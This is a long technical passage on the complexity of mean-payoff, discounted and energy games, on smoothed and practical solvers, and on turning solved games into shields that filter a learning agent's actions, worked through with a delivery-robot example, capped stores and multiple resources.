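The threshold problem's membership in both NP and coNP is evidence that it is not NP-complete, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP. If it were, NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. Loff and Skomra (2026), in *Smoothed Analysis of Policy Iteration and Value Iteration*, compare the situation to linear programming in the 1970s. The simplex method worked well in practice but took exponential time on some inputs, and in 1979 Khachiyan found a polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The comparison doesn't prove that a polynomial algorithm exists for games. Factoring whole numbers, posed as a yes-or-no question, is also in both classes and has no known polynomial algorithm for ordinary computers.

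The threshold problem belongs to even smaller classes, UP and coUP, in which a correct answer has exactly one valid proof. Kozachinskiy (2020), in *Polyhedral value iteration for discounted games and energy games*, recalls that mean-payoff games reduce to discounted games in polynomial time. The values of a discounted game are the only solution to a set of equations that relate each state to its successors, so they can serve as the unique proof.

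In 2017, Calude and colleagues solved parity games in quasi-polynomial time, where the exponent grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input size. Any parity game with m states can be converted into a mean-payoff game by replacing the number p on each move with the weight (−m)ᵖ, so that the largest number on a cycle determines the sign of the cycle's sum. The conversion does not work in the other direction, and Cadilhac and colleagues note that the quasi-polynomial methods do not extend to mean-payoff games. The converted weights can also be far too large for simple value iteration. With 100 states and numbers up to 10, the largest weight is 10²⁰.

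### Bounds for arbitrary weights

In 2019 Dorfman, Kaplan and Zwick sped up value iteration by predicting repeated updates. In the game with the charger across town, the estimates of dock, traffic and jam keep pushing each other up by 1. Their algorithm identifies such a group, calculates how far it can rise before another move becomes relevant, and raises the whole group by that amount in one step. It also solves the game first with halved weights and then corrects the result. The running time is

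O(min(mqW, mq·2^(m/2)·log W)),

so the number of digits in the weights now matters much less, but the number of states appears in an exponent. With 40 states, the second term is smaller only when the weights reach tens of millions.

Austin and Dell'Erba (2023) describe three mistakes in the published pseudocode in their *Errata*. The code could make a jump when the state that triggered it no longer needed one, which pushed estimates too high. It did not refresh its counters after a jump, and it left states on the list of problems after a jump had fixed them. They found small games that trigger each mistake and contradict the lemmas used to prove correctness and running time. They repaired the code and proved the lemmas again, so the bound still holds.

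Kozachinskiy proved a version of the bound that omits the factor log W and holds for arbitrary real weights, and Ohlmann showed that the 1988 algorithm of Gurvich, Karzanov and Khachiyan satisfies a similar bound. Pseudo-polynomial bounds have improved only slightly. Kozachinskiy reports an improvement that lowers the factor W to W^(1 − 1/m).

Randomised algorithms have better guarantees. Zwick, in July 2026, analysed an algorithm that starts from any strategy of one player, removes a random move that the strategy doesn't use, and solves the smaller game recursively. If the removed move cannot improve the resulting strategy, the algorithm is finished. Otherwise it switches to that move and starts again on the full game from the improved strategy. For a player with k states and a ≥ 2k moves, the expected running time is

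e^O(√(k ln(a/k))).

The earlier analysis of this algorithm had √k in place of k inside the logarithm. The tighter bound matters most when the number of moves is proportional to the number of states, because the bound then drops from e^O(√(k ln k)) to e^O(√k). With exactly two moves per state, the expected number of improvement steps is at most e^(2√k). For 100 states, this limit is about 485 million steps, compared with about 10³⁰ possible strategies.

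Such a bound is subexponential, meaning it grows more slowly than any exponential function of k but faster than any polynomial. The average is over the algorithm's random choices, so the bound holds for every game, and the answer is always correct. Ohlmann (2026) states in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* that no deterministic algorithm with a subexponential bound is known. He proposes his own algorithm as a candidate but does not prove that it has such a bound.

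### The other payoffs

The threshold problem becomes easier if late rewards count for little or not at all. For a fixed horizon of N steps, the value of each state can be computed backwards from the end. With no steps left, every state has value 0. With k steps left, each move from a state gives a total, which is the move's weight plus the next state's value with k − 1 steps left. The state's value is the total that is best for its owner. This takes N rounds over all moves.

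For a discounted sum, the same kind of update also multiplies the next value by λ, so each round shrinks the error by that factor. Reducing the error to a tenth of its size takes 22 rounds at λ = 0.9 and about 2.3 million at λ = 0.999999. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time for a fixed λ, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known when λ is part of the input and may be very close to 1. Kozachinskiy found the first deterministic algorithm whose running time is a fixed number to the power m, whatever the discount factor.

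Total payoff is at least as hard as mean payoff. If the agent can guarantee an average of at least zero, it has a positional strategy that keeps the total, and therefore the total payoff, at −(m − 1)W or above. If it cannot, the environment can drive the total to minus infinity. A polynomial-time algorithm for total payoff would therefore also solve the threshold problem for mean payoff. Positional strategies again provide proofs for both yes and no answers.

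| Payoff | Polynomial algorithm for the threshold problem? | Known guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Total after N steps | yes, if N is at most polynomial in the size of the graph | N rounds over all moves |
| Discounted sum, fixed λ | yes | polynomial in m and 1/(1 − λ) |
| Discounted sum, any λ | unknown; in NP and coNP | about 3.2^m deterministic; subexponential randomised |
| Mean payoff | unknown; in NP and coNP | O(mqW) or about 2^(m/2) deterministic; subexponential randomised |
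| Total payoff | unknown; in NP and coNP | at least as hard as mean payoff |

Deciding whether any initial credit suffices for the energy objective has the same complexity as deciding mean payoff with threshold zero. Value iteration also computes the least sufficient credit, within the same O(mqW) bound.

### Slightly perturbed weights

All these bounds describe the worst game of a given size, and many worst cases are artificial games built to slow down a single algorithm. Smoothed analysis measures how an algorithm performs when small random errors disturb its input. Spielman and Teng developed it in 2004 to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice. For games, an opponent first chooses any graph and any weights between −1 and 1. Each weight then receives independent random noise, for example from a normal distribution with standard deviation ρ. An algorithm runs in smoothed polynomial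 time if its running time on the disturbed game is polynomial in the size of the graph and in 1/ρ. If the original weights range from −100 to 100 units, ρ = 0.01 corresponds to errors of about 1 unit.

The first claim of this kind for mean-payoff games, made in 2011, was wrong and was retracted. In 2024 Loff and Skomra proved a result for ergodic graphs, in which the two players cannot trap each other in separate parts of the graph. The delivery robot's graph is ergodic, but it would not be if we added a distant charger from which the robot never returns, because the agent could also keep the token at the dock by charging there.

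Two papers from October 2026 remove the restriction. Loff and Skomra show that their earlier algorithm works on every graph, and they add three value-iteration algorithms with similar guarantees. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, independently prove a similar result and also bound the expected running time. That bound is stronger than Loff and Skomra's guarantee, which holds with high probability but allows an algorithm to take exponentially long on a small fraction of disturbed games. Restarting the algorithm would not help on those games, because the noise is part of the input.

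Noise helps because it makes near-ties between strategies unlikely. Loff and Skomra replace the mean-payoff game with a discounted game with λ close to 1. For arbitrary weights, λ may have to be exponentially close to 1 before both games have the same optimal strategies. Once noise is added, λ only needs to be polynomially close to 1 with high probability, and known methods can solve that discounted game in polynomial time.

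The result applies to the game after noise is added to its weights, so it doesn't guarantee anything definite about the original game. Suppose a robot can survive only by waiting at its dock, and waiting has weight 0. If noise changes that weight to −0.001, no finite credit is enough. An engineer therefore can't add noise to a difficult game and trust the answer for the original. The theory is better suited to measured weights, which already contain errors, than to exact weights such as those obtained from a parity game.

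It also does not extend to games with random moves. Asadi and colleagues cite a proof that policy iteration, the method behind their result, can take more than polynomial time on Markov decision processes even with such noise. This limit is specific to policy iteration, since linear programming solves these processes in polynomial time.

Both papers deal with discounted sums and mean payoff rather than credits. However, a strategy that guarantees an average of at least zero also keeps the agent safe if it starts with a large enough finite credit. Once the strategy is fixed, only the environment has choices, so a shortest-path calculation can find in polynomial time how much credit the strategy needs. That credit is sufficient, but another strategy may need less, as the earlier example of the fast charger showed.

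### What solvers achieve in practice

Experiments suggest that the choice of algorithm greatly affects running time. Cadilhac and colleagues describe simple value iteration as prohibitively slow in practice because it often shows its worst-case behaviour. They left it out of their tests, along with the algorithm of Dorfman, Kaplan and Zwick, which often timed out in earlier experiments.

Their own method raises the estimates in larger steps. Each round uses a two-player version of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to calculate how much the agent must lose before its first gain, instead of looking only one move ahead. It then adds the results to the estimates and adjusts the weights so that the sum of every cycle stays the same. On the game with the charger across town, the first round gives 5 at the dock. In the second round, deliveries with their adjusted weights bring no gain while the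 roads are jammed, so the agent can reach a gain only by driving across town. The estimate jumps to 1,000,000 after two rounds, which replace about three million single updates.

Cadilhac and colleagues tested this method and several others on about 1,000 parity games from an annual competition for synthesis tools, and on random energy games. They used an ordinary desktop processor and allowed 60 seconds and 10 GiB of memory per game. The fastest general solver for energy games was QDPM, which Benerecetti, Dell'Erba and Mogavero had developed from a similar idea. It was almost ten times as fast as the basic look-ahead method, though part of this difference comes from programming optimisations rather than the algorithms themselves.

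Specialised solvers were faster overall on parity games, but the energy-game methods, whose times included converting each game, performed better on instances designed to be hard. The look-ahead method needed only a linear number of rounds on one family of games designed to make a related algorithm take exponentially many steps.

A variant that alternates between the agent's and the environment's point of view needed two rounds on the same family. It finished on every game in the tests and was often much faster than the basic method. Its answers are correct whenever it stops, but its inventors could not prove that it always does, so an engineer cannot count on getting an answer. The basic method always stops. Cadilhac and colleagues know of no games on which it takes more than a linear number of rounds, but they expect someone to find games on which it takes exponentially many.

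## Turning a solved game into a filter on actions

A shield that keeps cumulative reward above a floor needs only one number from the solved game for each of the agent's moves, the move's least sufficient credit. If a move e has weight w and leads to state t, this is

need(e) = max(0, ℓ(t) − w),

where ℓ(t) is the least sufficient credit of t. The shield stores these numbers in a table and keeps the agent's current credit c in a counter. Whenever the agent is about to move, the shield allows e if c ≥ need(e) and blocks it otherwise. After every move, whichever player made it, the shield adds the move's weight to the counter. It never has to look ahead while the agent runs, because the table already accounts for everything the environment could do later.

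### Why the credit never runs out

The proof shows by induction on the number of steps that the credit is always at least ℓ(s), where s is the current state. This holds at the start if the agent begins with a sufficient credit. Suppose it holds in s, with credit c.

- If the agent moves in s, then ℓ(s) is the smallest need(e) among the moves out of s. The shield therefore allows at least one move. Whichever allowed move the agent picks, c ≥ ℓ(t) − w, so it arrives in t with c + w ≥ ℓ(t).
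- If the environment moves in s, then ℓ(s) is the largest need(e) among the moves out of s. So c ≥ ℓ(t) − w for every move the environment can make, and again c + w ≥ ℓ(t).

The claim therefore holds in the next state too. Since ℓ is never negative, the credit never falls below zero, and the agent always has an allowed action. The proof holds however the agent chooses among the allowed actions.

For the delivery robot, the table contains 0 for charging and 5 for delivering. Here is a run that starts at the dock with 5 units:

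| State | Credit | Allowed actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| dock | 5 | charge, deliver | the robot delivers |
| traffic | 3 | (environment's turn) | the road jams |
| jam | 0 | get through | the robot gets through |
| dock | 4 | charge | the robot has to charge |
| dock | 5 | charge, deliver | the robot delivers |
| traffic | 3 | (environment's turn) | the road is clear |
| dock | 8 | charge, deliver | the robot chooses freely |

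The jam uses up the whole reserve, but the credit never goes negative. Even if every road jammed from then on, a robot that delivers whenever it can would alternate between one charge and one delivery and still complete a delivery every four steps.

The shield blocks no more than it has to. If c < need(e), the agent would reach t with credit below ℓ(t), and the environment could then push that credit below zero whatever the agent did.

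The proof uses only inequalities, so it also holds if the table's numbers are higher than necessary, such as the 6 units for a delivery that came from counting in units of 2. Numbers that are too low are dangerous, and value iteration produces them if stopped early, because its estimates rise from zero. For example, if the charger is broken and the solver stops after three rounds, the table would require 5 units for a delivery, although no amount of credit is enough. A robot with 5 units would set out and return from a jam with 4, and the shield would then allow no action.

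### Templates that describe every safe strategy

In *Quantitative Strategy Templates*, Anand and colleagues develop a general theory of such tables. A quantitative strategy template is a function Π that gives, for each of the agent's states u and each credit c, a set Π(u, c) of moves out of u. The only condition is that extra credit never removes a move:

Π(u, c) ⊆ Π(u, c′) whenever c ≤ c′.

Each move therefore has an activation value, the smallest credit at which it enters the set, and the template consists of one number per move. A strategy follows the template from a given credit if it makes only active moves. If it reaches a state with no active move, the template no longer restricts it.

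A template is winning if every strategy that follows it wins from every state where the agent can win. It is maximally permissive if every winning strategy follows it. The shield's table has both properties for the energy objective, so where the agent can win, the shield allows exactly the winning strategies.

Anand and colleagues compute the activation values with a version of value iteration that works on moves instead of states. Each move e starts with the estimate g(e) = 0. If e has weight w and leads to t, one round replaces g(e) by

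- max(0, min g(e′) − w) if the agent moves in t,
- max(0, max g(e′) − w) if the environment moves in t,

where e′ ranges over the moves out of t. An estimate above mW becomes infinite. The robot's game takes two rounds, and a third confirms that nothing changes:

| Round | charge | deliver | clear road | jam | get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
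| 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

After one round, delivering appears to need only the 2 units it uses directly. After two rounds, it also has to cover the 3 units a jam would take. In every round, g(e) equals the state estimate for t minus w, or zero if that is negative. An engineer can therefore use an ordinary state-based solver, with the same O(mqW) bound on running time.

The template is maximally permissive because every move that a winning strategy makes is active. If a winning strategy, even one with unlimited memory, makes a move e with credit c, it then keeps the credit non-negative whatever the environment does. So c cannot be below the least sufficient credit of e, which means that e is active. For example, the shield would never intervene if the robot delivered only on prime-numbered visits to the dock, provided it held at least 5 units each time.

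For mean payoff, the same template is winning, because a floor on the total implies an average of at least zero, but it leaves out some winning strategies. A mean-payoff game has no starting credit, so Anand and colleagues count a strategy as following the template if it does so from some credit of at least mW. This credit can be much larger than mW. For example, "deliver fifty times, then charge forever" has an average of 1, but if every road jams, the robot can make the fiftieth delivery only if it started with at least 54 units.

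Every winning strategy with finite memory follows the template if the starting credit is large enough. If the strategy has k memory states, the game and the memory together form a graph with km states. As with positional strategies, the environment cannot reach a negative cycle in this graph, so the total never falls below a fixed level, which Anand and colleagues give as −2kmW. With a credit of 2kmW, the strategy therefore also wins the energy game, so it follows the template.

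With infinite memory there may be no such level. The robot from the first section that makes extra deliveries more and more rarely has a long-run average of zero, but its total eventually falls below every level. The shield will therefore eventually block one of these deliveries, whatever credit it starts with. An agent that must keep its cumulative reward above a fixed floor loses no valid strategy this way, because every strategy the template leaves out would eventually take the total below that floor.

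### When an action becomes unavailable

A robot may find an obstacle that the game doesn't include, such as a person standing in a doorway. A single positional strategy gives it no alternative, but with a template it can switch to any other active move. Anand and colleagues suggest that the robot use its sensors to estimate how likely each active move is to succeed, and choose the most promising one.

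If some moves become unavailable, the shield's table stays correct as long as every state of the agent keeps at least one of its moves with the smallest activation value. Each state's least sufficient credit then stays the same, and so do the activation values of the remaining moves. For example, if the road out of the dock closes, the robot can still charge, which needs 0 credit, so the table does not have to be recomputed.

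If the charger breaks, the dock loses its only move with need 0, and the solver has to run again. It can start from the old values instead of from zero, because removing some of the agent's moves can only increase the credit the agent needs. If the robot can still use 4 units to drive to the fast charger from the earlier example, the least sufficient credit at the dock rises from 0 to 4. If the robot has only 3 units when the charger breaks, the new table allows no move from the dock.

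The original guarantee did not cover this fault, because the environment's possible moves did not include breaking the charger. If a designer adds that move to the game in advance, the shield makes the robot keep at least 4 units whenever it is at the dock.

To test how often a template needs recomputing, Anand and colleagues built 245 mean-payoff games, with up to 500,000 states, from the parity games of an annual competition for synthesis tools. They deleted the agent's moves at random until the least sufficient credit changed for some state, and repeated this ten times per game. In most games, they could delete a considerable share of the moves before any credit changed. Random deletions may be less disruptive than real faults, though, because one broken part can remove the only move that restores the reserve.

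### Why two templates cannot simply be intersected

Suppose an agent has two stores, battery charge and cash, and neither may fall below zero. Computing a template for each store and allowing only the actions that both permit does not always work. For example, the agent might have a single state and two moves. Buying electricity adds 1 unit of charge and uses 2 units of cash, while selling it adds 1 unit of cash and uses 2 units of charge. Each store is easy to protect separately because the agent can repeat the move that fills it. The battery template allows buying at any charge and selling with at least 2 units of charge. The cash template allows selling at any cash level and buying with at least 2 units of cash.

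An agent that starts with 10 units of each passes both checks at first. But each move reduces the combined holdings by 1, and after eighteen moves the agent has 1 unit of charge and 1 of cash. The battery template then blocks selling and the cash template blocks buying. The intersection fails because each template relies on the agent being able to devote all its later moves to one store. No strategy can sustain both stores here, whatever credits the agent starts with.

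With several mean-payoff objectives, the agent's winning strategy may need infinite memory. Anand and colleagues can construct one such strategy from the templates for the separate objectives, but they cannot construct a template for the combined objective.

Templates without quantities are easier to combine. They mark moves that the agent must never make, may make only finitely often, or must keep making. In *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates*, Anand, Baier and colleagues (2026) combine such templates for games in which both players move at once. The combined template is winning unless its marks conflict, for example if the only move that the agent must keep making from a state is one that it may make only finitely often.

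A single credit table can also be combined with marks that forbid a move or limit it to finitely many uses. The two conflict if the marks cover every move with the smallest activation value in some state. The algorithm of Anand and colleagues then sets the values of those moves to infinity and solves both parts again, repeating until no conflict remains. The result is winning in the states the algorithm reports, but the algorithm may leave out states that the agent could win. For example, it bans a conflicting move altogether even if the agent could safely use it a few times.

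The authors measured this loss on their 245 games by requiring the agent to eventually stop visiting a random set of states, which made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the graph. Their program, QuanTemplate, missed some winning states in 10, 30 and 28 games respectively, or about 9% of all cases.

They also added five such requirements one at a time and compared QuanTemplate with an existing algorithm that starts from scratch after each addition. QuanTemplate was sometimes slower on the simplest games but about 10,000 times faster on the most complex ones. No implementation of the existing algorithm was available, so they wrote their own, and a more optimised version might narrow the gap.

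### A floor under a discounted sum

A shield can also guarantee a discounted sum of at least t, but it has to keep a different account. Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs (Technical Report)*, derive the rule and use it to restrict a planner that maximises expected reward. Suppose the next move brings reward r. The discounted sum is r plus the discount factor λ times the discounted sum of everything afterwards. To reach t in total, the later rewards must therefore have a discounted sum of at least

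(t − r)/λ.

This is the remaining floor, and the shield updates it after every move.

The shield stores worst-case values instead of least sufficient credits. The worst-case value v(s) is the largest discounted sum that the agent can guarantee from state s. If the agent chooses the move at s, v(s) is the maximum of r + λv(u) over the moves out of s, where r is the reward of the move and u is the next state. If the environment chooses, v(s) is the minimum. The shield allows an action if r + λv(u) ≥ t, where t is the current remaining floor.

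For the robot with λ = 0.9, the values are:

- dock: 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, from charging forever,
- jam: 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13,
- traffic: 8.7, the smaller of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 and −3 + 0.9 × 13 = 8.7.

Delivering first guarantees −2 + 0.9 × 8.7 = 5.83. With a floor of 5, the shield therefore allows both charging and delivering at the dock.

If the robot delivers, the remaining floor in traffic is (5 + 2)/0.9 = 7.78. A jam raises it to (7.78 + 3)/0.9 = 11.98, and getting through lowers it to (11.98 − 4)/0.9 = 8.86. Back at the dock, the shield blocks the next delivery because delivering guarantees only 5.83. Each charge changes the remaining floor from t to (t − 1)/0.9, so the gap between t and 10 grows by a factor of 1/0.9. The gap starts at 1.14 and must reach 4.17 before the robot can deliver again. The floor is 5.97 after twelve charges and 5.52 after thirteen, so the robot needs thirteen. Under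 the energy objective, one charge was enough after the same jam.

The proof that the floor holds resembles the proof for credits. The remaining floor never exceeds the worst-case value of the current state, so some action is always allowed. Let Dₙ be the discounted sum of the first n rewards and tₙ the remaining floor after them. Then Dₙ + λⁿtₙ = t at every step, and hence

Dₙ ≥ t − λⁿv(sₙ),

where sₙ is the state after n steps. The values v are bounded and λⁿ tends to zero, so the sum over the whole play is at least t. Chatterjee and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy which keeps the floor on every play uses only allowed actions.

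This guarantee applies to the infinite sum, not to what the agent has collected at any given time. When the robot returns from the jam, its discounted sum so far is −1.46, below the floor of 5, and later charging has to make up the difference.

Early rewards can also make the shield permanently inactive. If the robot begins by charging eleven times, the remaining floor drops from 5 to −5.93. Even if the robot then delivers forever and jams every time, the discounted sum is −5.39, which is above that floor, so the shield allows every action from then on. The robot's undiscounted total can fall without limit.

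Stopping the solver early is safer here than for credits. When no reward is negative, every round of value iteration gives a lower bound on the worst-case values, and a shield that uses these bounds still keeps the cumulative reward from falling below the floor. The shield may be stricter than necessary, but Chatterjee and colleagues show that it always leaves an allowed action if the bound at the starting state is at least t. If some rewards are negative, one can add a constant to every reward and raise the floor to match. For the robot, adding 3 to every reward raises the floor by 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.

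The paper illustrates the rule with a mining robot that doesn't know which of two types of ore it faces. Success brings 100 units, and the discount factor is 0.5. Two of the robot's methods are each suited to one type and fail permanently on the other. A slower method works on both types but may need several attempts, and a sensor takes one step to identify the type. With a floor of 12, the shield at first blocks the two type-specific methods and allows the slower method and the sensor. If the slower method fails once, the remaining floor doubles to 24. Trying it again would guarantee only 12.5, so the shield then allows only the sensor, which guarantees 25.

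### Shields that forbid states

In the method of Alshiekh and colleagues, the designer describes the safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment as two finite automata, then combines them into a game in which some states are unsafe. The solver finds the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid unsafe states forever. It starts with the unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the play into the set found so far. The states never added form the winning region. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that this takes time linear in the size of the graph. The shield then allows exactly the actions that keep the play in the winning region, without tracking cumulative reward.

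To protect a resource in this way, the designer must include its level in the states. Alshiekh and colleagues do this for their water tank, which holds up to 100 litres and must neither run dry nor overflow. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, while 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states because it tracks both the water level and the valve's recent settings. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds at full inflow could add 6 litres.

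The robot's credit has no upper limit, so a finite safety game can represent it only approximately. The larger graph from the previous section could do this with a copy of each state for every credit from 0 to 5, or 18 copies in all. Counting every higher credit as 5 is safe because it never overstates the reserve. But a robot with 20 units would have to charge after its first jammed delivery, whereas the credit-based shield lets it make sixteen in a row. Tracking credits up to 20 would fix this but take 63 copies, and a robot with 100 units would still have the same problem. The credit-based shield needs only two numbers and a counter for any starting credit.

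Safety shields can enforce non-quantitative rules, such as the three-second rule for the valve. To enforce such a rule alongside a quantitative one, a designer can include the valve's recent settings in the states of a quantitative game and still keep the credit in a counter.

Both kinds of shield are as permissive as their models allow, a property Alshiekh and colleagues call minimal interference. They prove that whenever their shield blocks an action, some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far could make that action lead to a violation.

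### Filtering before or after the agent's choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to pick from. In post-shielding, the agent proposes an action, and the shield replaces it if it is not allowed. Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shielding. Both give the same guarantee, because only allowed actions reach the environment.

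Pre-shielding lets the agent choose the best of the allowed actions, but it requires an agent that can accept a list of them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that several common learning algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have versions that can. The article demonstrates pre-shielding with a simulated delivery drone that has to avoid another, hostile drone. The shielded learner never collided during training. It reached about the same average reward as an unshielded one in a fraction of the time, since it didn't have to learn to avoid collisions.

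Post-shielding also works with a finished agent that nobody can modify, but the designer must decide which action the shield substitutes. A move with the smallest need is always allowed, though it may not be useful. Suppose the robot can also wait at the dock with weight 0, so that waiting and charging both need no credit. If the robot proposes a delivery at 4 units, the shield may make it wait instead. If the robot keeps proposing the same delivery, the shield can do so forever, and the robot keeps its credit but never delivers another parcel.

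Alshiekh and colleagues avoid arbitrary substitutions by letting the agent rank several actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked action it allows, and selects another only if it allows none of them. In one experiment, a robot had to visit two regions of a 15 × 9 grid while another robot circled the centre. Only the version with three ranked actions and no penalty for blocked proposals found the best path. This small test suggests that the choice of substitute can affect what the agent learns.

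If the agent is still learning, the designer must also decide what it should learn from a blocked proposal. The designer can penalize the proposed action or give it the reward of the action that replaced it. With the second option, the agent never needs to learn to avoid blocked actions, because the shield always replaces them. Even with penalties, blocked actions may remain in the final policy, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

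A learning agent should also observe the credit. Otherwise the robot at the dock could not observe why the shield sometimes executes its delivery and sometimes replaces it. Alshiekh and colleagues similarly let the learner observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. The agent, the environment and the shield then form an ordinary MDP, so a learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on MDPs still converges with the shield in place.

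## Capped stores, several resources and hidden information

The delivery robot has one store with no upper limit, and it always knows which state it is in. Real agents may have a battery with a maximum charge, depend on several resources at once, or not know exactly which state they are in. A shield is still possible in most of these cases, but the agent may need more memory and the solver more time.

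### Stores with a limited capacity

In *Infinite Runs in Weighted Timed Automata with Energy Constraints*, Bouyer, Fahrenberg and colleagues (2008) study two kinds of cap on an agent's credit. Under a discarding cap b, a move of weight w takes the credit from c to the smaller of c + w and b, just as a full battery wastes any further charge. Under a strict cap b, the agent loses as soon as its credit exceeds b, as when a water tank overflows.

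A discarding cap of 5 is just large enough for the robot to make deliveries. After a jam, one charge brings it back to 5 units, as before. After a clear road it would have 8 units, but the battery keeps only 5. With a cap of 4, the shield would never allow a delivery.

For a discarding cap b, the only change to value iteration is to set any estimate above b to infinity, because the agent can never hold that much. Bouyer and colleagues prove that both players still have positional strategies, so the problem stays in NP and coNP.

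When the store is capped, a good long-run average no longer implies that some initial credit is enough. In the earlier game with the charger across town, the robot can guarantee an average of 1, but the trip to the charger uses 1,000,000 units. A robot whose battery holds 1,000 can never make the trip, and jammed deliveries eventually drain its battery.

Under a strict cap, the robot loses at every capacity. If all roads are clear, charging adds 1 unit and delivering adds 3, so its credit at the dock rises on every cycle until it exceeds the cap. If the designer lets the robot wait at the dock with weight 0, it can survive, but a delivery is safe only if it starts with at least 5 units, in case of a jam, and at most b − 3 units, in case the road is clear. More credit can therefore make an action unsafe. In other games the safe levels may have gaps, so the shield has to store a set of levels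 for each action instead of a single number.

Bouyer and colleagues compare the two caps on a machine that repeats a cycle lasting one unit of time. Its energy falls at a rate of 3 in the first phase, rises at 6 in the second and falls at 6 in the third. The controller chooses how long each phase lasts. With a strict cap of 3, the machine can run forever from a starting level of 1. With a strict cap of 2, it can run forever only if it starts at 2. From 1.5, even the best timing leaves 1 unit of energy after one cycle and none after two, and the third cycle fails. With a strict cap of 1, the first cycle fails, but a discarding cap of 1 is enough because the machine can stay in the second phase after its store is full.

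A strategy for a strict cap has to depend on the credit as well as the state. For example, an agent that can only gain 1 or lose 1 at each step, with a cap of 1, has to alternate between the two. Making a copy of each state for every credit from 0 to the cap b gives an ordinary safety game, like the one for the water tank in the previous section. The number of copies grows exponentially with the number of digits in b.

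No algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in general. Bouyer and colleagues prove that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. It therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm. Whether one exists for an uncapped store is still unknown.

The proof uses countdown games. The players start from a number, say 100. In each round the agent chooses an amount to subtract, and the environment chooses the next state from those available for that amount. The agent wins if it reaches exactly 0. In the version with a strict cap of 100, the agent's choices add to its credit instead, and the only way to lower the credit is a move that subtracts 100. The agent can make this move only when it has exactly 100 units, so it must reach the cap exactly. Even without an opponent the problem is NP-hard, because the agent may have to pick numbers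 from a list that add up to exactly the cap.

If the agent also chooses how long to stay in each state, as in the machine with three phases, no algorithm can solve every strict-cap game, even with only one clock. The proof in *Infinite Runs in Weighted Timed Automata with Energy Constraints* turns a simple computer program into such a game. The program has two counters, x and y, and can raise, lower or test each of them for zero. The credit represents both counters at once as

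5 − 1/(2ˣ · 3ʸ),

with a cap of 5. No algorithm can decide for every program of this kind whether it eventually halts, so none can solve the games either.

### More than one resource

When an agent has several resources, each move has a weight for each resource, and no store may fall below zero. Velner and colleagues call this a multi-energy game. The electricity trading example in the previous section showed that protecting each store separately isn't enough.

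Positional strategies may fail even without an opponent. Suppose a robot needs charge and cash. Each step at the dock adds 2 units of charge and uses 1 unit of cash, while each step at a shop adds 2 units of cash and uses 1 unit of charge. If it stays in either place, it eventually runs out of cash or charge, so it has to keep travelling between them.

How much the robot has to remember depends on the length of the trip. If each trip uses W units of both resources, a round trip uses 2W of each. A calculation with the two totals shows that, on average, the robot has to spend at least 2W steps at each of the dock and the shop per round trip. With W = 1,000,000, a strategy without access to the credits has to count about two million steps before it leaves. W takes only a few digits to write, so the memory needed is exponential in the size of the game's description.

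Finite memory is always enough to keep every resource from falling below its floor. In any infinite sequence of equal-length lists of whole numbers, some later list is at least as large as an earlier one in every entry. A surviving agent therefore eventually returns to some state with at least as much of every resource as on an earlier visit, and it can repeat what it did after that visit. If each state has finitely many moves, this return happens within a bounded number of steps, whatever the environment does.

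The agent may need infinite memory for long-run averages. Suppose now that a step at the dock adds only 1 unit of charge and uses 1 of cash, a step at the shop does the reverse, and a trip uses 1 unit of each. With finite memory, the robot either stays in one place from some point on or keeps travelling at some minimum frequency, so at least one of its averages is negative. If it stays longer and longer in each place, travel becomes so rare that both averages tend to zero. But both totals fall without limit, so this strategy does not work for an agent that must keep its resources above a floor. Velner and colleagues show that the energy and mean-payoff problems are equivalent if the agent uses only finite-memory strategies.

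With several resources, it also matters whether the average is defined by lim inf or lim sup. With a single resource, the value was the same for both. In the last example, the robot could stay at the dock until its average charge was close to 1 per step, then at the shop until its average cash was close to 1, and keep alternating with ever longer stays. Both averages would then have a lim sup of 1, although no strategy gives both a lim inf above 0.

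| Question about several resources | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is some starting credit enough? | coNP-complete |
| Is some starting credit enough for a positional strategy? | NP-complete |
| Is a given starting credit enough? | 2EXPTIME-complete; pseudo-polynomial for a fixed number of resources |
| Can the agent keep every average at or above zero (lim inf)? | coNP-complete |
| Can the agent keep every average at or above zero (lim sup)? | in NP and coNP |

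Velner and colleagues proved all of these results except the one for a given credit. They showed that the problem with an unknown credit is coNP-complete, improving on an earlier algorithm that needed exponential space. It remains coNP-complete even if every weight is −1, 0 or 1. With a single resource, however, value iteration is fast when the weights are small.

The problem is harder when an engineer has a particular battery and budget in mind, as is usually the case. The agent may first have to build up its stores through a long series of trades without letting any of them run out. Jurdziński, Lazić and Schmitz (2015), in *Fixed-Dimensional Energy Games are in Pseudo-Polynomial Time*, proved that deciding whether a given credit is enough is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the running time can grow as an exponential of an exponential. They also showed that the problem has a pseudo-polynomial algorithm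 if the number of resources is fixed, which settled an open question for three or more resources. An engineer with two or three resources and small weights therefore avoids the worst growth.

A shield for several resources needs more than one number per action. If the robot can leave a state by paying 2 units of cash or by taking a detour that uses 2 units of charge, then 2 units of either resource are enough, but 1 unit of each is not. For each action, the shield can record the smallest sufficient combinations of resources and allow the action if the agent's stores cover at least one combination. The number of these combinations is always finite.

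### A resource and a task that never ends

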